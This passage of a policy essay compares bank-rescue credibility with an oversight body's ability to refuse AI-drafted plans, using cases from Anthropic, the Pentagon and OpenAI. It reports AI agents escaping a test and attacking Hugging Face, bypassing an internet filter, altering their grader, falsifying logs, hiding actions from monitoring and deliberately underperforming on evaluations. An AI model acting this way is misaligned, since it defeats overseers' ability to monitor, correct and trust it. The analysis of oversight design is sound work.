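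Two Federal Reserve governors opposed the rule. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, supported the aim of a stronger government bond market but doubted that the rule would achieve it. He estimated the reduction at the insured banks at $219 billion and called it unnecessary. Lisa Cook accepted the change for parent companies but worried about capital leaving the banks, according to American Banker's *Regulators finalize revised leverage rule for big banks*. The FDIC could still use that capital to restore a failing bank if it stays with the parent, but if another part of the group has lost it by then, the bank's shortfall is larger and refusing a bailout does more damage.

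In Chari and Kehoe's model, limits can change with conditions and should be tightest when bankruptcies would waste the most output. That could be in a recession or a boom, depending on the details. A decade without a crisis is not by itself a reason to loosen the limits, because they may have helped prevent one. The timing of the changes fits the idea that protections weaken as people forget the last crisis. US regulators proposed the higher leverage standard five years after the 2008 crisis and cut it twelve years later, while Switzerland, three years after its own crisis, is still debating how much more capital UBS needs. But two countries are thin evidence, and regulators correcting a badly set rule would also act after a few years of experience with it.

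## Promises to stop or remove AI systems that have been put to the test

Three organisations had to decide in 2026 whether to stop or remove an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, withdrew a pledge to pause its work if its safeguards fell behind. The US Department of Defense ordered its staff to remove Claude just as they were starting to use it in a war. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused some of its training and held back a new model. These decisions concerned whole systems, and the people making them built or used those systems. No oversight body rejected an AI-drafted plan, so each case tests only part of the argument.

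### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of AI capability and the safeguards each one required, such as protection against theft of the model. Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if a model was going to reach a level before the required safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that later adopted similar policies (*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI that gives their own views).

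Anthropic had to enforce the pledge on itself. Its developers proposed new models, and its managers decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to pause. The alternative to going ahead was to pause while competitors carried on.

Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contains the pledge. Anthropic's main reason is that the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what every leading developer does. It argues that if it alone stopped to build safeguards, less careful companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". Unlike the power board's fallback, Anthropic's was bad because of its rivals. By the company's argument, it would have been bad even if no customer relied on Claude.

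Anthropic had foreseen this problem. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The second version greatly widened this exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was going to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. So the policy already allowed Anthropic to carry on in roughly the situation it later gave as its reason for dropping the pledge.

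Williams and Freund point out that using the clause would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even if it added a lot. Anthropic similarly says that the pledge itself gave it an incentive not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement would have meant expensive safeguards or a pause.

According to Williams and Freund, one of the old thresholds was a model that could fully do the job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. If a model could do nine-tenths of that job, someone at Anthropic would have had to decide whether that counted, knowing how much a yes would hurt the company. A bank supervisor who dreads closing a bank has a similar reason to accept an optimistic valuation of its loans, but the supervisor does not own the bank, whereas Anthropic would be judging its own model. Version 3.0 drops this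 threshold and keeps a higher one, a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards at the same level but changed its starting point for future ones. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not have similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If two equally advanced companies both followed the old rule, each would see the other's strong safeguards and keep its own. If both followed the new rule, each would wait for the other to strengthen its safeguards first. Farhi and Tirole's banks are in a similar position, since each keeps reserves only if it expects the others to.

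Critics said Anthropic had never committed itself to anything, because it could rewrite the policy whenever it liked. Yet some of its employees had described the policy as tying the company to the mast. Defenders replied that a new kind of policy was bound to change a lot, and that they had mainly hoped it would lead to regulation, which now looks unlikely. If so, Anthropic reversed itself partly in response to new information. But the critics are right that the pledge was not a commitment in the economists' sense, because Anthropic could cancel it and the only penalty was a loss of trust.

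Williams and Freund at first disliked the change. They thought the pledge had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that actually pausing would have been a credible sign that the company took the risks seriously. They became less worried partly because they had never thought a pause was likely, and partly because of the escape clause. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain commitments it won't honor. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

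If informed outsiders already doubted the pledge, dropping it probably removed less restraint than it seems. It may still have removed some, because a 40 percent chance of refusal was enough to deter a bad plan in the earlier numerical example.

Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". If it decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. Outsiders review the reports only in narrow circumstances, so the company mostly judges its own progress. It promises to keep at least its current protections once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But according to Williams and Freund, it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could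 not keep even its remaining commitments.

### The Pentagon's order to remove Claude

In March 2026, Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The Pentagon used it mainly to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and find patterns in them.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, after Anthropic refused to back down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars it from military contracts. Here the Pentagon was the reviewer and Anthropic was the proposer, but the Pentagon was rejecting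 a supplier's terms rather than an unsafe plan. Its threat did not make Anthropic change those terms. Anthropic may have doubted that the Pentagon would carry it out, or cared more about the limits than about the contract.

The US and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the military used Claude in the war. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Contractors had to stop using them on defense work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical national security operations "where no viable alternative exists". Applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

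This escape clause is less strict than it looks, because the units that depend most on Claude qualify most easily, having no viable alternative. No other company's model was on the classified systems in March, so quite a lot of the work there might have qualified.

People working on replacing Claude expected it to be slow. On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer thought it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Joe Saunders, who runs a government contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for classified or military networks could take 12 to 18 months. The report, carried by Military Times, also describes staff going back to Microsoft Excel for some searches that Claude had done. The software company Palantir had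 used Anthropic's coding tool to build parts of Maven, the Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence, and would have to rebuild them.

Some people delayed because they did not expect the order to last. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would reach an agreement before the deadline. Officials also considered removing Claude in a way that would be easy to reverse. Like the hospitals that stop maintaining their generators, people who expect a refusal to be reversed prepare less for it, which makes it more disruptive when it comes.

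The order did leave time to find substitutes. Hegseth had said Anthropic would keep supplying its services during the phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

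In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, estimated that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, whatever people thought of the dispute. He also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster. But Michael had an interest in making the change look good, and in March a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best of the models and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers.

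The Pentagon missed its deadline by about five weeks. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC had asked because several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran. According to *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, MyJoyOnline's copy of the BBC report, sources described Claude as embedded in Maven, but Michael had said all of the Maven work moved "months ago". The reason for the delay is unclear. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said the time it took shows that such tools are "not just plug and play".

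Even so, the whole process took a little over seven months, much less than Saunders had estimated for certification alone. The main evidence that it is complete is the department's own statement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), when CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", supply-chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, which leaves room for other uses.

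The order still faces a legal challenge. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down one designation, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found it reasonable to worry that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

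Even if Anthropic won, the Pentagon would probably not return to Claude quickly, because it has already done much of the work of replacing it. A promise to refuse normally becomes harder to keep as dependence grows, but the Pentagon has spent seven months reducing its dependence on one supplier, so its promise is easier to keep now than it was in March.

There are two reasons to be careful about drawing lessons from this case. First, Judge Lin found that the designation reflected a "desire to make a public example" of Anthropic. A reviewer that wants to punish a proposer gains something from refusing, so it will tolerate a worse fallback than a reviewer that only compares the consequences. Second, the substitutes had limits too. OpenAI's Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier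 Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The exact terms may differ, but these limits sound much like the ones the Pentagon had rejected, so replacing Anthropic may not have removed the restrictions.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had taken a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

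The next pause followed an incident on 20 September. A model in training, trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, got around a weak internet filter to question an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown that staff expected did not happen, even though nobody had a reason to prevent it. The failure caused confusion, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

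OpenAI then paused training and some internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access.

OpenAI itself decided that its protections were good enough to resume training. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

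OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to release in October. Internal tests had found problems with the model's safety and with how it handled tasks without authorisation, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes this as holding a model back when it needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. So OpenAI has postponed the release but may not have cancelled it.

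According to the same post, OpenAI now requires a model to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and again before it is released to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI published this account after the pauses, so the case is better evidence of what a company will do than of whether it will keep a promise made long in advance.

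Refusing was probably easier because customers did not yet rely on GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose a thousand firms could each save $1 million a year by switching to a new model. If OpenAI held it back for three months, each firm would miss out on $250,000 in savings it had never had. If OpenAI withdrew the model two years after release, each firm would lose its existing savings and might also have to spend $2 million rebuilding its software. The model could be equally dangerous in both cases.

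The September pause disrupted some of OpenAI's own work, because its employees use the models for practical tasks. OpenAI also paused despite having competitors such as Anthropic, but 11 days gave it little time to fall behind. Under its old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause until it could protect its models from theft by a foreign state. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says that the highest security standard under discussion cannot currently be met, so a pause that depended on it would have no foreseeable end.

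By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and in November California's attorney general sued the company over its testing practices. Releasing a model that exceeded its instructions could have brought more lawsuits and driven away customers. The plan looked worse than usual and the fallback was fairly mild, so OpenAI might have refused even if it had never promised anything.

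### Who could go back, and what refusing cost

| Case | Who could reverse it | Cost of refusing | Substitute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Falling behind rivals, perhaps for a long time | None, unless rivals paused too | Withdrawn |
| The Pentagon's removal of Claude | The president or the defense secretary; courts could also strike it down | Disrupted work in wartime, and months of rebuilding | Other companies' models | Reported complete, about five weeks late |
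| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | 11 days of lost training and some lost internal use | Not needed for so short a pause | Kept until OpenAI judged its defences adequate |
| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Delayed sales | The models customers already had | Still on hold in mid-November |

Nobody outside these organisations could have made them keep their promises. A court could stop the Pentagon from excluding Anthropic, but it is hard to see how one could have forced the Pentagon to keep excluding it if Hegseth had changed his mind. The refusals that went ahead therefore did not depend on a binding commitment. They are better explained by what each organisation stood to lose by refusing. OpenAI's losses were limited, and the Pentagon had several months to reduce its own. Anthropic faced losses with no clear end and could not reduce them alone.

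Three organisations are too few to separate these causes, and their motives were very different. Anthropic and OpenAI were also judging their own products, while the Pentagon was judging another company's. The Pentagon's case is the most informative about dependence because it is the only one in which people had to give up a system they already used for important work.

The Pentagon could replace Claude because other suppliers were available, much as a failing bank can be sold when there is a healthy buyer. Santander could take over Banco Popular's business, and OpenAI, Google and xAI could take over much of Claude's work. Other suppliers would not help if all the leading models had the same fault at once, just as a bank buyer is hard to find when most banks are in trouble. The Pentagon mostly replaced one AI system with others, so it is about as dependent on AI as before. The staff who went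 back to Excel were closer to the position of a city that has to run its grid without an AI planner, but they were doing only some of Claude's work.

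## Whether an oversight body could bind itself to reject AI-drafted plans

The Pentagon had months to replace Claude and several other suppliers to choose from, whereas the power board has one planner, no engineers and a vote that afternoon. The board should want to bind itself only if a binding promise would improve the plans it receives, because otherwise refusing a bad plan only adds to the harm.

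### Would an AI planner respond to expected approval?

Bank managers can predict what a government will do and act on the prediction. An AI planner might do the same, but the board's votes could also shape its plans through training, even if it predicts nothing. Suppose the supplier updates the planner every year, scoring each plan by the money it saved if the board approved it and at zero if the board refused. Plans that keep every line under the temperature limit save $1 million, and the board always approves them. Hotter plans save $3 million. If the board approves one hot plan in five, hot plans score $0.6 million on average, and training steers the planner away from them. If it approves half, they score $1.5 million on average, and training steers the planner towards them. The switch comes at an approval rate of one in three. A city that renewed whichever planner had saved the most money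 would see a similar drift.

Only the board's past votes matter in this process, so a promise it has never had to keep has no effect on the planner. But the supplier could also train the planner on simulated cases in which a reviewer refuses every unsafe plan, without causing any blackouts. Regulators have no comparable way to train bankers. The method would fail if the planner learned to tell the simulations from the real board. This is a realistic worry, since Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, cites experiments in which leading models recognised an evaluation and deliberately underperformed on it.

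There is some evidence that AI agents act to influence their own scores. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents under evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 altered the program that graded them and falsified logs of their own activity. That behavior is quite different from drafting riskier plans because a city has lost its engineers. The idea that a dependent reviewer leads to riskier plans is inferred from how training works. Researchers could test it by training the same model once with a strict reviewer and once with a dependent one, then comparing the plans.

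The supplier's managers can guess how the board will vote. They will pay for the testing that keeps hot plans out if they expect refusals, but may not if they expect approval. Khomyn, in *Anthropic’s record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights the growing risks*, argues that each AI developer bears only a fraction of the losses from safety failures but captures the rewards of moving fast. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered into up to $517 billion of computing agreements in eleven months, many running for years, which makes any delay expensive.

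But developers do not always take as much risk as they are allowed to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. No law required the delay. The measured evidence on expected leniency comes from the German banks, which took more risk when they had more reason to expect a rescue.

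Grid users may respond to a believable promise to refuse bad plans even if the planner and its supplier don't. The hospitals that let their generators decay did so because of the board's record of approvals, so such a promise would give them a reason to maintain the generators. There is little evidence on how AI users would respond. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey, conducted for a software vendor, that they describe as rough. In it, 82 percent of organisations had discovered unapproved AI agents at work, and only a fifth had a set procedure for retiring agents. This suggests that many organisations are not ready to switch their agents off, but it does not show that they are relying on someone else's approval.

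A binding promise would therefore probably improve the supplier's testing and the users' preparations. Whether the promise would change the model itself depends on how the supplier trains it.

### Where the comparison with banks holds and where it breaks

In both cases, each decision to rely on the proposer makes refusal a little worse for everyone, though it is sensible on its own. Officials who refuse also cause visible harm at once, while a bad plan they approve may never go wrong, just as the board's hot line has a 98 percent chance of causing no fire.

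| | Failing bank | AI planner | Effect on refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the reviewer decides | Rarely | Every day | Easier |
| Partial refusal | Some creditors lose, others don't | One line or one district | Easier |
| Spread of the damage | Depositors elsewhere may run | Mostly local, unless many cities share a faulty model | Usually easier |
| Recognising a bad case | The bank runs out of cash | The plan may look sound | Harder |
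| Emergency repair of the fallback | The central bank lends overnight | Operators need years of practice | Harder |
| How outsiders judge the promise | Bond prices | No market price | Harder to check |

The city example was a little unfair to AI planners because it gave the board one plan and no time. A real planner can draft another plan in minutes. In the first year, the engineers could have avoided the hot line by burning $2 million more in fuel, and the planner could probably do the same. The board would then choose between a $10 million risk and a $2 million fuel bill, and it would refuse the hot plan even with no engineers left. It could also accept most of a plan and refuse one part, for instance by paying a few factories to shut down for the afternoon.

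The full $40 million is at stake only when another draft won't help. That happens if the planner can't do better, or if the board suspects it of hiding something, because a second plan from the same planner can't restore trust. Dependence on the planner therefore weakens a promise to send back bad plans much less than it weakens a promise to stop using a bad planner.

Daily decisions also help the board build a reputation. A board that values a gain next year at 90 percent of the same gain today values a gain tomorrow at about 99.97 percent. In the earlier example, a reviewer with a fallback of −300 needed a discount factor of about 0.9 to refuse, and a board that decides daily is well above that. This assumes that one refusal convinces the supplier and that the board survives the blackout.

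The numerical example also assumed that the reviewer can tell good plans from bad. If it sometimes can't, it needs both good detection and firm resolve, because its chance of refusing a bad plan is the product of the two. A reviewer that spots 60 percent of bad plans and refuses 60 percent of those it spots refuses 36 percent of all bad plans, just short of the 3/8 (37.5 percent) needed to deter the proposer. Detection can also come too late for a plan that the board must approve by the afternoon. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that engineers at OpenAI saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

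The board might use a second AI model to check the plans. Suppose this checker catches 60 percent of ordinary faults but none of the faults it shares with the planner. If half of all bad plans come from shared faults, it catches only 30 percent of bad plans, and even a board that rejected every plan the checker flagged would not deter the supplier. If both models come from one supplier, a board that stops trusting the supplier loses both its planner and its checker. Bank supervisors have a milder version of this problem, since they rely on a bank's own figures for its loans.

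The fallback is also harder to repair. Mehta notes that central banks can flood the system with money when financial safeguards fail, and that nothing equivalent exists for a misaligned AI system. The board cannot create experienced operators during a heatwave either. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that even people with the right skills may be in the wrong place, and distinguishes the capacity an organisation has from the capacity it can use in time. For example, the Swiss air force flew only during business hours in 2014 and had to call on France and Italy when an incident happened outside those hours.

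### Whether AI firms are becoming too big to fail

Some people think governments will soon be unable to let AI companies collapse. In September 2026 Jeff Schmid, who runs the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the industry was becoming a "too-big-to-fail AI ecosystem" but did not answer the question, according to CNA's *Need to understand if AI "ecosystem" getting too big to fail*. When he first raised it in August, large technology companies had nearly $2.4 trillion in AI spending commitments, according to The Next Web's *whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’*. Chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers also invest in one another, so trouble at one can spread to the others.

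Bhardwaj's argument in *If the AI bubble does burst* is closer to the power board's problem. He argues that as governments build AI into healthcare, schools and courts, people's lives will come to depend on the companies that supply it, and taxpayers will have to save those companies. On this view, the danger comes from dependence on the service as well as from the sums invested.

In late 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, floated the idea of a federal "backstop", and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no bailout. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* gives several reasons to believe Sacks. OpenAI employs few people compared with the carmakers that the US government rescued in 2008–2009, other firms could reuse its data centres, and AI is unpopular with voters. Leicht thinks OpenAI gains mainly from seeming too big to fail, because investors and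 partners feel safer and officials find it harder to withdraw their support. Banks benefited similarly by borrowing at lower interest rates. But he also finds it hard to see how OpenAI could fail without much of the industry failing too, even though the country needs AI more than it needs any one company.

A supplier's bankruptcy would be easier for the power board to handle than an unsafe planner. If the supplier went bankrupt, a receiver or a rival could keep the same planner running under a new owner, much as regulators plan to keep a failed bank's branches open. But a new owner would not make an unsafe planner safe, so to refuse it the board needs a different one. Competition keeps refusal easy only if the rivals' models really differ and the city can switch in time. The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude.

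Rivals may also be less independent than they look. *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* (Sharma, 2026) describes how Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, which then spend money on their investors' cloud services. Sharma wants competition authorities to unwind these holdings so that one failure doesn't set off others. If two competing planners ran on the same cloud, one outage could stop both.

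### Rules and reviewers that might bind the board

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes the board's predicament in terms from safety engineering, which treats a system as a controller that gives instructions to a process and watches the results. In one scenario, the controllers know they should take an AI system offline but won't, because they depend on it economically, operationally, politically or psychologically. The paper catalogues possible failures without estimating how common each one is, but distinguishing the kinds of dependence helps in choosing a remedy. The city's dependence is operational, so it needs a better fallback. If powerful investors were protecting the planner, the city would need a reviewer they couldn't dismiss. If officials had staked their reputations on buying the planner,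 they might not see its faults at all. A better fallback wouldn't fix that, because the officials would be misjudging the plan, which is a different problem from time inconsistency.

A trigger suits the temperature limit because instruments can measure temperature, and the grid's own equipment could discard any plan that exceeds the limit. Terms such as "unsafe" or "deceptive" make poor triggers because someone has to decide whether a plan meets the description. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who propose triggers for AI developers, accept that rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it" to the people who define and check the trigger. They want each developer to publish how long a model took to build, how long independent experts took to check it, and a rule, written in advance, about which checks must be complete before the next major step.

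The board could borrow that rule for upgrades and refuse any new version of the planner until independent experts had finished reviewing the last one. This promise would be quite easy to keep, because a city that refuses an upgrade still has its current planner. Even with no engineers left, it would only go without an improvement it has never had. The rule does not protect against a fault in the version already running.

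Mehta proposes safety requirements that tighten automatically, modelled on the capital rules that banks got after 2008. The scheme covers the models that developers use internally. Its main measure of potential damage is

training compute × autonomy × reach

where autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely deployed models in the industry. A high score would bring stricter isolation, more audits and slower deployment. If the city's planner went from running one district to running the whole grid, its reach might rise from 0.1 to 0.5, and its score would rise fivefold. The measure therefore tracks reliance to some extent. But it counts how much a faulty planner could damage and ignores how much harm switching it off would do. Two cities with the same planner would get the same score, even if one had kept its engineers and the other had not. Mehta also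 wants developers to prepare emergency shutdown plans, partly because writing them reveals hidden dependencies, and those would come closer to measuring what the board needs to know.

Mehta concedes that the metrics are estimates based on other estimates and could give false assurance. The scheme would start as a voluntary pilot, and the US agencies it would rely on have no power to enforce it.

The proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues centers on a stricter, independent reviewer. AI developers have offered to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but an evaluator can only observe and report. The proposed supervisor could also stop training runs above a certain size, releases of models above a certain capability, and the use of agents outside a restricted environment. A pooled fund would pay the supervisors, so that no developer paid the people checking it, and the person with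 the power to stop this work would not report to the company's chief executive.

Nobody has tried this design, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions. They acknowledge that it would begin as a contract, which "binds least when it matters most", since a developer facing a costly stop could withdraw or move its work abroad. They want a law to follow. In late November 2026 Amodei suggested giving the US government the power to block training or releases, while Sacks said the plan would favour large companies that can afford to comply. By 2 December Congress had passed nothing, according to Ya Libnan. In September, experts told the Associated Press that AI companies were trying to set the terms of their own oversight before selling shares to the public, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). If they succeed, the reviewer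 may be more lenient than the design intends.

The state could give the power board a supervisor like this, an inspector with the authority to void plans. He could probably force the supplier to test its planner in the spring. But on a hot afternoon, with the governor on the phone and blackouts an hour away, he would be in the position of a central banker facing a unanimous legislature. Even a law does not guarantee that he would act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator never used its strongest power on Credit Suisse, despite years of concern about the bank. They therefore propose also recording and reviewing a supervisor's decisions not to act.

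To discourage overrides, the body would require officials who approve an unsafe plan to sign the approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for every important decision, and published reasons whenever somebody overrides a warning. Reviewers would later judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, and would not punish bad luck. That is fair, but it removes most of the deterrent when dependence on the AI's plans is heavy. Reviewers would probably clear a board member who accepted a $10 million risk to avoid $40 million in blackouts.

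The same record could work better for earlier decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to cover the decisions that made a release inevitable, as well as the release itself. In the city, it would show who decided not to replace each retiring engineer, and why. That person could not claim that the alternative was a blackout, because at the time the alternative was paying an engineer's salary.

### Keeping refusal affordable

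The board's fallback can be worse than the planner, as long as it does less damage than the worst plans the board wants to refuse. On a peak day, a small crew with an old scheduling program might run the grid cautiously and buy expensive power from neighbouring cities, at an extra cost of $8 million. The board would then refuse the plan with an expected loss of $10 million even if it had made no promise to, though it would still approve one with an expected loss of $7 million. *Is AI too big to fail?*, an opinion article in The Fulcrum by the law professor Kevin Frazier, similarly proposes requiring public services to keep non-digital procedures for emergencies.

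The same crew would keep the damage from a binding rule to $8 million on a day when no plan can stay below the temperature limit.

A second planner costs less to keep than a crew, but how much it helps depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose each planner drafts a bad plan one day in twenty. If their faults are unrelated, both plans are bad on one day in 400, or about once a year. If a fifth of each planner's bad days come from a fault they share, both plans are bad about four days a year, and on most of those days they are bad in the same way, so comparing them doesn't reveal the fault. Mehta lists what developers have in common, including model designs, training data, cloud providers, evaluation tests and staff who move between companies. The scheme would watch for a single trick that defeats the safeguards of two or more developers' systems. The board should at least ask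 where a second planner came from before paying for it. An older, simpler program might be worse on ordinary days but more useful as a check.

Limits on reliance keep dependence from developing. Frazier also wants governments to avoid relying too much on any one model. If the city's cost of refusing rose evenly from $2 million with no AI planning to $40 million with only AI planning, it would reach $10 million when the planner ran about a fifth of the grid. Capping the planner's share there would give up most of the savings. The true cost probably stays low for longer, since engineers who still run half the grid keep in practice, and then climbs steeply as they leave. The board would therefore do better to cap the cost of refusing than the planner's share. It might halt further rollout once a yearly test put that cost above $8 million. Like any spending on spare capacity, the cap would face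 pressure every year from people who could see only the savings from removing it.

Expiring approvals reverse what happens if the board does nothing. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every AI agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. Renewal becomes a formality if stopping would be a disaster, so the date matters. In April, when demand is low, a week without the planner might cost the city $3 million, and the board could credibly decline to renew it. If the approval expired in August, renewal would be a formality. The weakness is that a planner that worked well until April may draft its first bad plan in the August heat, after the board has renewed it.

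The board can find out whether its fallback works by rehearsing it. If the small crew costs $8 million when it copes and $40 million when it fails, the board needs to be about 94 percent sure the crew will cope before it refuses the $10 million plan, and a board that has never tried the crew has no grounds for that confidence. One rehearsed day each spring would keep the crew in practice and show the supplier that the board can manage alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", and would have outsiders watch the test. Mehta would time how long people take to notice and fix a problem. A mild day in April is an easier test than a heatwave, so the board might add simulated failures, or rehearse for one hour in July.

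### Exit plans in European finance

European financial firms already have a legal duty of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA; European Union, 2022) requires them to keep exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, and to take into account that the supplier might fail. This would probably cover an AI model that an outside company supplied to a bank for such a function.

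DORA also requires that the firm be able to end the contract in certain circumstances. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's copy of the rules, these include proven weaknesses in how the supplier manages its risks, and arrangements that leave the authorities unable to supervise the firm effectively. The second condition would also suit AI oversight. A city's contract could let it leave if independent experts can no longer check the planner's work. The city would then not have to prove that any particular plan was bad.

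According to Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026), a vendor's guide, a firm needs a separate exit plan for each such contract and must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming its service to customers. Taken literally, this means that the firm should lose almost nothing by leaving, so it would not be dependent in the sense used here. Few firms are likely to achieve that with a service they use every day. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*, which relays a compliance company's views, warns that a firm may have every right to end a contract and still be unable to leave in practice.

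The firm that depends on the service writes the exit plan, whereas a bank writes its own living will and may gain if nobody dares to use it. A firm that wants bargaining power over its supplier has a reason to make its exit plan work. But it also has a reason to save money on a plan it hopes never to use, so somebody still has to test the plan.

The EU also looks at dependence across the whole financial system. The European supervisory authorities used firms' registers of technology contracts to identify the most critical suppliers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They designated 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. A similar register of AI planners would show how many cities relied on the same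 model, which no single power board could see. This matters because if a hundred cities refused the same planner on the same day, they would all be trying to hire the same engineers and buy power from one another.

Exit plans mainly help a firm leave a supplier over weeks or months. They would help the power board replace a planner it no longer trusted, if another supplier had a planner without the same fault. The board would also need a plan for the first afternoon, naming the people who would run the grid until the replacement arrived.
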